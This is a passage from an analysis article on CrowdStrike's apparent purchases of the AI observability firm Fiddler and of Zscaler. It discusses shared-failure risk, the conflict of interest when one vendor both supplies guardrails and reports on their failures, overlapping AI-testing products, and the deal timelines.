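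Fiddler would add a new way for such a fault to spread. Its guardrails can block text that they fail to scan, so a bad update could stop a business's agents even if all its computers kept running. If the same update also stopped the traces, engineers would lose the records they needed to find out what had happened, whereas a separate observability supplier would fail at a different time.

The acquisition also creates a conflict of interest. If Guardian failed to stop the fraudulent $890 refund and the furniture shop used Observe to find out why, CrowdStrike would be supplying the evidence about its own product's failure. It could influence what the shop finds without falsifying anything, because it chooses which fields Observe displays and which scores raise an alarm. The shop can protect itself by sending a copy of its traces to storage that CrowdStrike doesn't control, which is fairly easy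 because Fiddler uses OpenTelemetry.

Kurtz responds to such worries by arguing that separate suppliers are dangerous too. When he announced the Zscaler deal, he said attackers are "exploiting the seams and the gaps between companies' integrations". Kerravala agrees, but says a platform should have one set of data, one sensor and one system of rules, so that a detection on a laptop leads to action across the network without human involvement. Fiddler has its own libraries, data store and scoring system, so Observe would meet none of those conditions on its first day.

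Kurtz's argument is also stronger for attacks than for mistakes. An intruder who moves from a laptop to a cloud server may well escape notice if different companies monitor the two. A mistake such as using last year's returns policy doesn't move between systems and isn't concealed, so an independent tool could find it just as well.

### What Zscaler changes

Zscaler's service sits between a company's employees and the internet and controls which applications each person or device may reach. *5 Things To Know On CrowdStrike’s ‘Watershed’ Zscaler Acquisition Deal* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the chief executives of both companies gave the rapid adoption of AI agents as one reason for combining. Kerravala explains that an agent runs on a device but reaches its models, tools and data over the network, so a supplier that monitors only the device or only the network misses part of what the agent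 does.

By that reasoning, Fiddler supplies a third part, the text and decisions inside the application. But Zscaler could also make Fiddler's records less distinctive, because it can inspect the traffic customers route through it, which may include an agent's calls to its model. If so, CrowdStrike would have another source for the text of those calls, including from some machines without the Falcon sensor. Fiddler's value would then depend even more on judging the quality of an agent's work.

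The products also overlap elsewhere. In November 2025, Zscaler bought SPLX, which tests AI systems by attacking them. A year later, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode for the same purpose. Zscaler also sells its own prompt checks. If both purchases go through, CrowdStrike will own two AI-testing products and three sets of guardrails. It will presumably drop some of them, but Fiddler's customers can't yet know which.

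CrowdStrike and Zscaler already had more than 2,000 shared customers and 16 product integrations, Kerravala reports. GeekRadar's *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion* (2026) gives the example of a business that uses Falcon to assess a laptop and lets Zscaler take the result into account before the laptop opens a private application. After the merger, one company would own the data behind that decision and hold both contracts. Jay Chaudhry, Zscaler's chief executive, defended the merger by saying "there's only so much you can do" as partners. That may be true, but a customer unhappy with one product can replace it more easily when a different company sells the other.

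Even so, analysts broadly favour the deal. Those quoted by Kelly (2026), in *'Zscaler was the biggest network asset still for sale'*, think it may fill the last gap in CrowdStrike's platform, though questions remain for customers. LeMagIT's *Avec Zscaler, CrowdStrike se transforme en colosse* reports that analysts at the research firm Omdia see more advantages than difficulties. CrowdStrike has told investors that the merger will immediately increase free cash flow per share, even before any savings from combining the companies. That may reassure shareholders worried about the new shares CrowdStrike will issue, but it doesn't help customers who want to know which products CrowdStrike will keep.

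The timetable gives Fiddler some protection. CrowdStrike expects to complete the Zscaler purchase between August 2027 and January 2028, after shareholders and regulators approve it. Until then, competition law requires the two companies to operate separately, although they can plan the merger. If the Fiddler deal closes by the end of January 2027, CrowdStrike's engineers will have at least six months to work on Observe before they can start combining Falcon with Zscaler's much larger network.
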